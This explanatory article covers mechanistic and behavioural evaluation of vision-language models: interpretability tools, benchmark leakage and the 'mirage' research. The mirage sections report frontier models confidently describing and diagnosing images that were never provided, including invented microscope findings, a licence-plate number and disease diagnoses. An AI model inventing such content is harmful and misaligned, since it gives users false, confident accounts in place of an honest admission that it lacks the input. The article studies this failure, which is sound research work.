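# Mechanistic Evaluation of Multimodal Models: Linking Behaviour to Internal Mechanism

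## What is a mechanistic evaluation of a multimodal model?

A multimodal model is an AI model that processes more than one kind of input, such as text together with images, audio or video. Researchers usually judge such a model by its answers to a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions. In a mechanistic evaluation, they also examine the internal computation that produced the answers to check whether it used the input it should have used. The tools come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Most work so far is on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text.

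### Two models with the same score

Two VLMs could each answer 80% of the questions in a picture quiz correctly. One answers from the image and fails on blurred or crowded pictures. The other ignores the image and gives the answer that the question's wording makes likely, such as "yellow" for a banana or "red" for a stop sign. Researchers call this expectation from text alone the language prior. The second model scores 80% because four out of five pictures happen to match the prior.

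One test is to withhold the image. The text-based model still scores 80%, but the image-based model may do nearly as well because it can guess likely answers when it has no image. A high score without the image is therefore evidence about the questions more than about the model.

A better test is to change the image, for example by asking the same question about a photograph of a yellow banana and one of a green banana. The text-based model gives the same answer both times, so it never gets both right. If the image-based model is still right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both right in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8). VQA v2, one of several benchmarks that *GroundBench* (2026) reviews, consists of such pairs. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) argues more generally for testing whether answers change when the visual evidence does.

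Outputs are enough for these two models, and they can also expose some subtler faults. Suppose a VLM answers "green" whenever there are leaves in the picture, because most photographs of green bananas show them on the tree. It passes the paired test, but a tester can expose the fault by recolouring the fruit and leaving the leaves unchanged, or by masking the picture square by square and recording which squares affect the answer. Outputs do not show where in the computation an error arose. When a model calls a green banana yellow, the colour information may have been lost in the first stages of processing, or it may have reached later stages intact, where the language prior overrode it. The model needs better vision in the first case and better use of visual information in the second.

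Real models also differ in this way, though less starkly. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares models of about seven billion parameters whose accuracies ranged from 67.8% to 73.2%. LLaVA-1.6 scored 10.8 points higher than VideoChat (65.4 versus 54.6) on visual grounding, a measure of how much an answer depends on the image supplied.

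### From image to answer

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of a VLM that writes text as a vision encoder joined to a large language model (also called the decoder) by a bridge module (also called the projector). LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model used in many of the experiments, is a convenient example to follow as it processes the photograph of the green banana and the question "What colour is the banana?"

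The encoder cuts the photograph, scaled to 336 by 336 pixels, into 576 square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. It also mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch of banana skin can carry information about the leaves behind it. This mixing matters when researchers try to infer locations from the vectors.

The projector, a small network, maps each vector into the space the decoder uses to represent words, where every vector has 4,096 entries. The resulting vectors, called image tokens, form one sequence with the tokens of the question, which are words or pieces of words. The decoder then processes both kinds of token in the same way.

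The decoder has 32 layers. At each layer it holds one vector for every token in the row, the hidden state, and each layer adds to the hidden state it receives:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the state after the attention part has added its output. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the token's own position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, then transforms each position separately. Because each head and MLP adds its output to the hidden state, researchers can ask how much any one of them contributed.

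In LLaVA, the image tokens come before the question, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the question cannot affect the hidden states of the image tokens. Any image information used in the answer must pass through attention heads from the image positions to later ones. BLIP, an earlier VLM, instead brings in the image through separate cross-attention layers.

To produce its answer, the model multiplies the final hidden state at the last position in the row by an output matrix, $W_U$. This gives one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If "green" has a logit of 14 and "yellow" one of 12, the difference of 2 makes "green" about 7.4 times as likely, since $e^2 \approx 7.4$. Many experiments track only this logit difference for the first answer token. It captures shifts too small to change the answer,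 and researchers don't have to grade whole sentences.

### Behaviour, mechanism and competence

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the behavioural study of a model as the study of input–output pairs on a finite test set, with the model as a black box. Mechanistic study examines how the model's behaviour relates to its activations (the hidden states and other intermediate values) and the parameters that produce them. Each kind of study can be used to evaluate a model. Mechanistic evaluation includes behavioural evaluation, because an account of the internals would be of little use if it had no bearing on outputs.

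Mechanistic evaluation looks inside a model because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) connects this to multiple realizability, an old idea in the philosophy of mind. A test set can rule out some mechanisms, but it is finite, and two models that agree on all of it may respond differently to the next image. Behavioural and mechanistic evaluation work well in sequence. A behavioural test finds a pattern, and mechanistic work then investigates how the model implements it, as *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) recommends.

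An evaluation also needs a standard, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand what the computation ought to depend on. Interpretability research in general doesn't require this, because a researcher who wants to understand a model can report whatever they find inside it. In the banana example the standard is easy to set, since the answer should depend on the colour of the fruit in the picture. There is no clear standard for a prompt like "write a poem about this photograph".

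Another pair of terms, performance and competence, comes from linguistics. Performance is what a model outputs. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses competence to mean the internal mechanisms and general knowledge a model possesses, possibly beyond anything its text reveals. A model can perform better than its competence at vision warrants, like the text-based model in the quiz, or worse, like a model that holds the colour green in its hidden states but answers "yellow". Most measurements of competence show only that a model holds some information, not that it can use it.

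### The basic tools

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from hidden states. To build one for colour, a researcher runs the VLM on thousands of labelled pictures, saves the hidden states at one layer, such as layer 16, and trains the classifier to predict the label. If it succeeds on new pictures, the information is present at that layer in a form the classifier can extract, though the VLM may not use it. If the probe fails, the information may still be present in a form the classifier can't extract. A large probe may also compute the property itself from other information in the hidden states. Sheta and colleagues, who probed eight VLMs, guarded against one version of this problem by training a second probe on shuffled labels and comparing the two.

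The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies a hidden state from an earlier layer by the model's output matrix, $W_U h_\ell$, to give the answer the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. For the green banana, it might show "yellow" before layer 20 and "green" from then on. That would suggest the model switches answers around layer 20, but the method assumes that earlier layers store information in the same format as the last layer, and they often don't. Like a probe, it shows what a researcher can recover from a hidden state, whether or not later layers use it.

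Ablation means removing part of a model's computation and measuring how its behaviour changes. A researcher can set a head's output to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, or block attention from the answer position to the image tokens (attention knockout). If the VLM then switches from "green" to "yellow", this suggests that its answer depended on what the researcher removed. However, a large effect may partly reflect disruption to other parts of the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing at once, while permanent damage there causes only a passing deficit, because the sudden change also upsets the circuits downstream. A small effect may also hide a real dependence, because later components partly compensate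 when researchers ablate attention heads.

Activation patching replaces hidden states in one run of the model with those from another run. Let the logit difference between "green" and "yellow" be +2 for the picture of the green banana and −3 for the picture of the yellow one. Run the model on the yellow banana, but at layer 12 overwrite the image tokens' hidden states with those saved from the green banana's run. Suppose the difference rises to +1. The share of the effect recovered is

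$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{yellow}}}{m_{\text{green}} - m_{\text{yellow}}} = \frac{1-(-3)}{2-(-3)} = 80\%$$

where $m$ is the logit difference in each run. In a model like LLaVA, the same patch at the entrance to the decoder would recover 100%, because it amounts to swapping the pictures. The information lies in how recovery changes from layer to layer and position to position. Recovery that collapses at layer 20, for instance, would suggest that by then the colour has left the image tokens for the text positions. ICLR Blogposts' *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, a review of these methods, distinguishes two directions. Restoring a good hidden state in a spoiled run tests whether that state is sufficient for the answer; spoiling it in a good run tests whether it is necessary.

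Patching gives direct causal evidence, but only for the images and the kind of change the researcher chose. Results can depend on whether the researcher adds random noise to an image or substitutes a matched one, and on how success is measured. The recovery share also becomes unstable when the two original runs barely differ, because its denominator is then close to zero.

In circuit analysis, researchers look for a small set of components and connections that together perform most of a task. A common procedure is to patch the connections one by one and discard those with little effect. To check the result, researchers disable everything outside the circuit by substituting values from a reference run, then measure the circuit's faithfulness, which is the share of the full model's performance that remains. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variation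 in behaviour, so a good part of the computation usually happens outside the circuit, often in backup routes and in components that handle unusual inputs. Other circuits might also pass the same check. The method is still new for multimodal models, and in February 2025 Lin and colleagues listed extracting task-specific circuits as an open problem.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its hidden states, or removing one, while it runs. The simplest way to find a direction is to take the difference between two averages of hidden states. Jin and Harrasse's *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models* describes a text-only case in which researchers averaged hidden states over questions that call for reasoning and over questions that call for recall, then added or removed the difference to strengthen or weaken reasoning. Successful steering shows that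 the direction can influence the output, but not whether the model relies on it without steering. A direction that works for one model or task may also have no effect on another.

All of these tools require access to the model's activations, and most also require changing them. Companies that offer a model only through a chat window or an API usually allow neither, so the experiments use open models.

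### From correlation to prediction

Different tools support different kinds of claims, and much confusion in the field comes from mistaking one kind of evidence for another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. Probes and the logit lens belong on the bottom rung, association. A probe for colour supports only the claim that colour is decodable at this layer. The next rung is intervention, which includes ablation, patching, steering and circuit tests. These support claims that a particular change alters the answer under the conditions tested. The top rung is the counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened on one particular input under a change that nobody made. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. Joshi and colleagues cite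 cases where such inferences failed, including accurate probes whose directions had no reliable effect as steering vectors, and circuits that broke down when the inputs changed.

For evaluation, predicting new cases is a more useful top step, because evaluators want to know what a model will do with pictures that are not in the test. By Jin and Harrasse's definition, a mechanistic explanation must identify the computation responsible for a behaviour and predict how interventions will change it. Hu and colleagues explain how to make such predictions. An intervention that changes the answer establishes that a component is causally relevant, but the same effect is usually compatible with several accounts of what the component does. The researcher should therefore commit to one account and derive from it where an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay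 the same.

In the banana example, suppose patching has identified a few heads in the later layers. These heads might copy the colour of whichever object the question names, or they might copy the most common colour in the picture. Both accounts fit the results so far. To test them, a researcher can show the model a green banana among a dozen red apples, ask for the banana's colour, and patch the heads' outputs into a run where the answer was "yellow". The answer should change to "green" under the first account and "red" under the second. If it changes to "green", and the first account also predicts the results for fruit and colours that weren't used to find the heads, there is reason to expect it to hold for untested pictures. Few published studies test an account this thoroughly.

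A small text-only experiment shows both the appeal of the approach and how hard it is to get right. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) trained two copies of a small language model to turn English requests into database queries. One copy had the schema (the list of the database's table and column names) during training. The other never did, so it had to memorise which names tend to go with which requests. On unseen requests, the memorising model got 93.5% of the names right, compared with 99.1% for the model trained with the schema.

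The researchers then tested both models on 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the schema. To pass on a pair, a model had to meet three conditions. Changing the word had to shift the logit difference by at least 0.4. Patching in the original hidden state at that word, at a single layer, had to recover at least 90% of the shift. The layer that most often achieved this recovery across all examples also had to achieve it for that pair. The schema-trained model passed on 76 pairs and the memorising model on 59.

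A gap of 17 points is wider than the gap in name accuracy. But 59 passes is a lot for a model that never saw a schema in training, which suggests that the conditions detect something looser than proper use of the schema. A simple behavioural control in the same study separates the two models far better. When the schema was left out of the prompt, the schema-trained model's share of fully correct queries fell from 94.0% to zero, while the memorising model's share was 72.1%. An internal test therefore does not necessarily separate models better than a behavioural one. Habibi and colleagues limit the method to tasks with a well-defined intended procedure, and note that their thresholds need calibrating on models whose mechanism is already known.

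### Several names and no founder

No single paper or group founded this programme, and it has no agreed name. Sheta and colleagues refer to competence analysis, Habibi and colleagues to mechanism-aware evaluation, and *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) to an "operation-centric mechanistic framework". Many of the relevant experiments appeared as interpretability research, with no mention of evaluation.

In 2021 researchers at OpenAI found neurons in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, that responded to the same concept whether it appeared as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. In 2023 Palit and colleagues adapted causal tracing, a form of activation patching, from text models to BLIP, and found that the image influenced answers mainly in late layers. Studies of LLaVA followed in 2024, mostly of where visual information goes in the network. Work turned towards evaluation in 2025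 and 2026. In October 2025 Sheta and colleagues released VLM-Lens, a toolkit that extracts hidden states from 16 families of VLMs, with the stated aim of going beyond accuracy scores. Work in 2026 was more diagnostic. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines probes, matched image pairs and patching to find out why changing the picture fails to change the answer. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimate what share of a model's errors occur even though its hidden states contain the evidence for the right answer. By November *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) had extended the approach to omni models, which handle several kinds of input and sometimes answer the same question differently depending on its form.

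## Does a high benchmark score show that the model used the image?

A high score does not by itself show that the model used the image, because the wording of many benchmark questions gives away much of the answer. The simplest check is to remove the images and run the benchmark again. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested some of the strongest models of early 2026 this way, and they kept most of their accuracy. The models also often described the missing images in confident detail, which the paper named the mirage effect.

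### Describing pictures that are not there

To measure the effect, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories that range from chest X-rays to birds, number plates and floor plans. Each question asks about an image that is not provided. They sent the questions without further instructions and had GPT-5 check each response for any mention of a missing image or any sign of uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of responses with neither. It averaged more than 60% across models that included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Adding an instruction common in benchmark testing, to base statements on the visual evidence, raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

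The descriptions were specific and differed between models. For the same absent microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate it had not been shown. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of absent medical image, 200 times each. It reported diseases more often than normal findings, and its common diagnoses included melanoma and a severe type of heart attack. However, the prompt in that experiment stated that one image was attached, so the model had some reason to assume there was one.

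### The mirage score

The mirage rate measures how readily a model answers without an image, whether or not the answer is right. For accuracy, Asadi and colleagues defined the mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}}}{a_{\text{image}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{blind}}$ is a model's accuracy on a benchmark without the images and $a_{\text{image}}$ is its accuracy with them. They computed the score for four models on six benchmarks, three medical and three general. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

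Suppose a model gets 76% of four-option questions right with images and 56% without. Its mirage score is 56/76, or 0.74. But random guessing alone would earn 25% in both runs. Subtracting that from each gives a corrected score:

$$\frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c} = \frac{56 - 25}{76 - 25} = \frac{31}{51} \approx 0.61$$

where $c$ is the accuracy expected from chance. The 0.74 means that the model gets 74 right answers without images for every 100 it gets with them. The 0.61 compares what is left after luck. If a model either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random, 56% accuracy means that it knows about 41% of the answers, and 76% means that it knows 68%. The ratio of those two shares is 0.61. Neither figure is the share of right answers for which the model ignored the image. A model that can guess that a stop sign is red may still use the photograph when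 it has one.

The correction matters most when a model does poorly even with the images. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) applies it to a three-billion-parameter model on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams. The raw scores were nearly equal, at 0.83 and 0.85, but the corrected scores were 0.27 on BLINK and 0.66 on MathVerse, so most of what the model kept on BLINK was luck.

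The 70–80% in Asadi and colleagues' headline result is not corrected for guessing. By their counts, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% of MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, correctly without images and 76.0% with them. That gives a mirage score of 0.63, or 0.45 after subtracting from both figures the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They also state that on every benchmark, every model's accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. By their own counts, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks. It scored 32% without images and 69% with them on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, a gain of 37 points. On the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 38% and 78%, a gain of 40 points.

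### What the questions give away

*MMGist* (2026) identifies two reasons models can answer benchmark questions correctly without the images. Sometimes the wording or the answer options make only one answer plausible, and sometimes the question requires only general knowledge. In its tests, models answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a benchmark about science diagrams, from the text alone.

Benchmarks also contain patterns that a human reader would not notice. To test how well a model could score using such patterns, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and scored more than ten percentage points above the average radiologist. It could not have memorised the benchmark before this training,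 because it was released about nine months before ReXVQA. The result is strong evidence that ReXVQA's answers can be predicted from the text of its questions. It is weaker evidence about the frontier models, which may have used the X-rays to reach their lower scores. The small model also had an advantage over the radiologists, because it had trained on 100,000 examples of how the benchmark's questions are written.

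Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without saying so. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher without the guessing instruction in 23 subject categories, lower in five and equal in two. The researchers infer that the model has two modes, and that when it assumes an image is present it uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. This is possible, but they tested one model and did not examine its internals, and the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason. Whatever the explanation, a check that tells the model to guess can miss questions that it would answer correctly without the image.

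To repair existing benchmarks, they propose B-Clean. It runs every model under comparison without images, removes each question that at least one of them got right, and then compares the models, with images, on the remaining questions. With three models, B-Clean removed about three quarters of MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. Many of those questions must have been removed because of lucky guesses. If three models guess at random among four options, at least one is right 58% of the time. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, applied the same rule with five models. It flagged 61% of multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70% they would expect from pure guessing. It flagged 17.5% of open-ended questions, which are hard to get right by luck.

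The scores after cleaning are hard to interpret too. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, although the questions have at most five options, so random guessing would earn at least 20%. This is likely because the filter keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, and the model often gives that answer even with the image. Two models also switched order on two of the three benchmarks, but they ended up only 1.1 and 2.0 points apart on about 500 questions, so the switch could be due to chance.

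### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced those that Asadi and colleagues tested. Recent mirage scores range from near zero to near one, and much of the variation comes from the benchmark. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) introduces 522 tasks in intuitive visual reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, a mirage score of 0.12. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which tested 28 models on science questions, total accuracy fell from 35.5% with images to 21.0% without them, a mirage score of 0.59. When the image was missing, the models acknowledged this in only 9.2% of runs.

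Ahmed and colleagues tested the same five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on different benchmarks. Without the images, average accuracy fell from 89% to 12% on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, but only from 60% to 57% on MicroVQA. (GPT-5.5 returned nothing for most questions when the images were removed, so these figures come mainly from the other four models.) Careful wording can remove most of the problem of models answering without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used a benchmark that controls how questions are phrased, and models lost 34 to 61 points without the image even on the easiest version of the questions.

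Newer models still tend to answer when they should not. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, paired questions with a black image, a wrong image from the same field or a wrong image from another field. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 76% of these without expressing doubt, Kimi K3 92% and GPT-5.4 97%. (The published rates are lower, between 57% and 73%, because they also count questions with the right image in the total.) Prompting the models to decide first whether the image matched the question reduced the rates to between 15% and 24%.

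Mirage rates depend heavily on the prompt and on who judges the responses. Ahmed and colleagues found that telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly raised its rate from 45% to 90%. They also had people check 420 responses from versions of that model. These readers put the rate at 25%, while a judge that read only the response, as in the two studies of mirage rates, put it at 49%. Most of the excess came from tests with wrong images, where the judge could count a mirage even when the model accurately described the picture it was given. The judge and the readers largely agreed on blank images, so Phantom-0, which has no images, is probably less affected by this overcounting than tests with wrong images.

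### Which questions need which input

An overall score doesn't show which questions need the image. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sort questions into four kinds. A question is visual-dominant if the image and answer options are enough to answer it, textual-dominant if the question text and options are enough, redundant if either combination is enough, and synergistic if it takes both the image and the question text.

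One redundant question asks which object in a picture has a green blanket on its back, and the options are a bicycle, a car, a horse and a building. Only a horse would normally have a blanket on its back, so the text alone is enough to answer. The picture is full of mounted horses, so someone who saw only the picture and the options would also choose the horse. A model that answers correctly may have used the picture, the text or both.

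The researchers had people answer 3,000 questions from three benchmarks with either the image or the question hidden, and labelled each question by whether most people could answer it in each condition. They tried to predict these labels from the answers of 14 models under four conditions: image and question, image only, question only, and neither. Labels predicted by directly comparing the models' accuracies matched the human labels for only 41.5% of questions, where random labels would match 25%. Any single answer may be a lucky guess, and a model that reads diagrams badly may fail even when the diagram contains the answer.

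Their method, SRCoD, reduces this noise in two ways. It borrows item response theory from educational testing, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. It also uses a separate estimate of how the information about the answer is divided between image and text. The result is a smoothed probability of a right answer in each condition. The score for synergy, for example, is

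$$p_{\text{both}} - \max(p_{\text{image}}, p_{\text{text}})$$

If a typical model would answer a question correctly 90% of the time with both inputs, 85% with the question alone and 30% with the image alone, the synergy score is only 0.05. The textual dominance score is 0.55, so SRCoD would classify the question as textual-dominant.

SRCoD matched the human labels for 61.3% of questions, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier method. That is accurate enough to compare the make-up of benchmarks, but not to determine what a single question needs. The human labels are also uncertain, because annotators agreed only moderately when part of a question was hidden. Zhang and colleagues note that the results also depend on the chosen models. If those models read molecular diagrams poorly, for example, the method may overstate how many questions require both inputs.

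### Looking for mirages inside the model

A model that answers from the text when the image is removed might still use the image when it has one, or it might answer from the text in both cases. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) looked for signs that models were answering from the text even with the image present, using the hidden states of two open VLMs, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

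They first needed examples of answers that did and did not depend on the image. The response alone does not show this, so they ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the response given with the image mirage-like if both runs produced the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage-like if, without the image, the model expressed uncertainty or declined to answer. They set aside cases where the model answered confidently both times but the answer or its wording changed.

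A probe trained on such labels might learn to recognise topics or turns of phrase instead. To make this harder, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write four paraphrases of each question. Some questions then produced both labels for the same image, depending on the phrasing. For each of these they kept one response of each kind as a matched pair. They trained four types of probe:

- a linear probe on the hidden states at one layer
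- a small two-layer network on the same hidden states, which can also detect non-linear patterns
- a linear probe on all layers at once
- a linear probe on the difference between the hidden states with and without the image

The second and third types did no better overall than the first on the matched pairs. The table gives the accuracy of the other two after training on matched pairs, where chance is 50%. The text baseline is a simple classifier that receives only the words of the response.

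| Model | Benchmark | Text baseline | Linear probe | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis | VQA-RAD (radiology) | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis | MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis | MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen | VQA-RAD (radiology) | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen | MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen | MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

Linear probes on the hidden states beat the text baseline by 1 to 13 points, so the hidden states probably carry some information about the label beyond the words of the response. The signal is weak in some cases, and the smallest set, Ovis on MedXpertQA, had only 18 examples. On that set, the text baseline scored higher than probes on the MLP outputs.

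The difference probes do far better because their input is the change in hidden states between the run with the image and the run without it. The matched pairs don't explain the advantage, since an ordinary linear probe on Ovis scored 72.2% across the three benchmarks after training on pairs and 71.4% after training on unpaired examples. The researchers also made the labels by comparing the responses from the runs with and without the image. Two nearly identical responses should leave similar hidden states, while an answer and a refusal should leave very different ones, so the probe may detect little more than whether the responses match. The text baseline cannot rule this out, because it receives only one response.

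The labels limit the other probes too. If a chest X-ray confirms what the question already suggested, a model that examined it properly would give the same answer with and without it, and the response would count as mirage-like. A model that refuses to answer without the image may still use the image poorly when it has one. The probes predict a pattern in the outputs that may or may not reflect use of the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues ran no causal test such as ablation, patching or steering, and they call their findings correlational.

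They also propose that mirages come in two forms, which they call textual bias and the spurious image. In textual bias, the model answers from the wording and ignores visual information. With a spurious image, it forms an internal representation of a picture that does not exist and answers from that. The distinction would matter in practice because rewriting questions could fix textual bias but perhaps not spurious images.

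Their evidence comes from differences between benchmarks. The linear probes worked best on VQA-RAD, which the researchers attribute to its mirages being mostly of one form. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the mirage-like cases there came from questions a person could not answer without the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. The researchers also measured how much the question's text helps the model, with what they call the Prior Harnessing Index:

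$$\mathrm{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

Here $a^*$ is the right answer, $Q$ is the question and $Q_\emptyset$ is the bare prompt "What is the answer?". For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question made the right answer about 3.3 times as likely, if the logarithms are natural. The average was 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the question made the right answer less likely. The argument is that if the model still answers confidently on VQA-RAD, it must be relying on something other than the text, such as an imagined picture.

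This does not follow, because a text-based guess can be confident and wrong, and the index measures only how far the text favours the right answer. VQA-RAD also uses yes/no and short free-form questions, while the other two use multiple choice, and this difference alone could make its labels easier to predict. The researchers trained separate probes on questions that did and did not seem to need the image. This should have improved accuracy if the split had separated the two forms, but it did not. They attribute this to a mismatch between what people and models need an image for, and present the two forms as a hypothesis.

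### Why training might allow mirages

Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on which form a mirage takes. Developers usually train VLMs to minimise cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the right answer. The best possible model that uses the image has a loss of $H(A \mid Q, V)$, the uncertainty about the answer $A$ that remains given the question $Q$ and the image $V$. The best model that ignores the image has a loss of $H(A \mid Q)$. The gap between them is

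$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

which is the information the image adds once the question is known.

Suppose 80% of the bananas in the training pictures are yellow and 20% are green, and the colour is always clear from the picture. A model that ignores the picture does best by giving "yellow" a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of about 0.50. Using the picture reduces the loss to zero. If 99% of the bananas are yellow, the average loss from ignoring the picture is only 0.056. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to use the image when the text nearly determines the answer.

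The second part of the explanation is that if every training question comes with the right image, the loss does not constrain what the model does when the image is missing or wrong. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then answers as if it had a typical image for that kind of question. Since people tend to collect medical images that show something notable, this could explain why mirages are biased towards disease.

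The mathematics shows that a model can ignore images and still come close to the lowest possible loss. The researchers point out that it does not show that training produces such a model. If there is any gap in loss between the two, the model that uses the image still has the lower loss.

Their experiments support the second part better than the first. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on ordinary questions with the right images, and its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 45% to 96%. When they added blank and wrong images to the training data, with a refusal as the correct response, the rate fell to 6%. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the rate at 77%, so the drop to 6% depended on including the invalid images. They also tested a remedy based on the first part of the theory, which rewarded the model for giving the right answer a higher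 probability with the right image than with wrong ones. In a preliminary study, this left the rate near its original level.

A model can produce fewer mirages without getting better at using images. After the successful training, the model's accuracy on valid images rose from 49% to 52%, but the share of them it wrongly declined rose from 2% to 22%. It had mainly learned to recognise when an image was blank or did not fit the question.

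### What can be learned without internal access

Anyone who can send questions to a model can remove the image, so this test works on models available only through an API. It can also show that a model used its images. If accuracy is 76% with images and 56% without, the images must have turned a wrong answer into a right one on at least 20% of the questions. They could have done so on at most 44%, the share that the model got wrong without them. These bounds assume that the model would give the same answers if asked again.

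In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6 Astra passed 67 of the 522 tasks without the images at least once in three attempts, but passed only four in all three. After a single run, an evaluator would have mistaken many lucky guesses for tasks that can be solved from the text alone.

An evaluator can also remove less than the whole image. MM-SHAP, which Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank introduced in 2023, was an early measure of this kind. It hides many different combinations of words and image patches and records how the model's prediction changes. From these changes it calculates each piece's Shapley value, which is its average effect when added to combinations of the others. The image's share of the total, ignoring plus and minus signs, is

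$$\frac{\Phi_V}{\Phi_V + \Phi_T}$$

where $\Phi_V$ and $\Phi_T$ are the summed sizes of the effects of the image patches and of the words. The measure needs no correct answers, so it can register use of the image even when the model is wrong. But a large share shows only that the image influenced the output, whether or not the influence was appropriate, and models may react oddly to pictures with pieces missing.

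When a model gives the same answer without the image, it may have ignored the image, or the image may have matched the language prior. Showing the model an image that contradicts the prior, like the green banana, can distinguish these cases.

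## When an answer contradicts the picture, did the model fail to see or fail to use what it saw?

Suppose someone recolours a photograph of a banana blue, and a VLM still calls the fruit yellow. If information about the blue colour never reached the decoder, this is a perception failure. If it did, but the language prior outweighed it, researchers call this a utilisation or arbitration failure.

The two explanations predict different things inside the model. If the model failed to see the colour, its hidden states should carry less evidence of blue in the runs that end in "yellow" than in the runs that end in "blue", and a probe should do worse on the "yellow" runs. If it failed to use what it saw, the evidence should be equally strong in both, and the runs should diverge only later, as the decoder turns its hidden states into an answer. Testing this requires comparing the probe's accuracy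 on failures and successes, because average accuracy can hide a difference between them. Some cases fall in between, such as when the colour reaches the decoder in a form its attention heads can't extract.

### Blue bananas in ten models

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues compared failures with successes in ten open VLMs of up to 72 billion parameters. They used pictures from Visual-Counterfact, the dataset used in *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025): 493 colour conflicts, such as the blue banana, and 727 size conflicts, which reverse the usual sizes of two objects.

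At every layer they applied the logit lens to the last position and compared the two candidate answers:

$$s^{(\ell)}_{\text{visual}} = \max_{t \in T_{\text{visual}}} \mathrm{LN}(h_\ell) \cdot W_U[t], \qquad s^{(\ell)}_{\text{prior}} = \max_{t \in T_{\text{prior}}} \mathrm{LN}(h_\ell) \cdot W_U[t]$$

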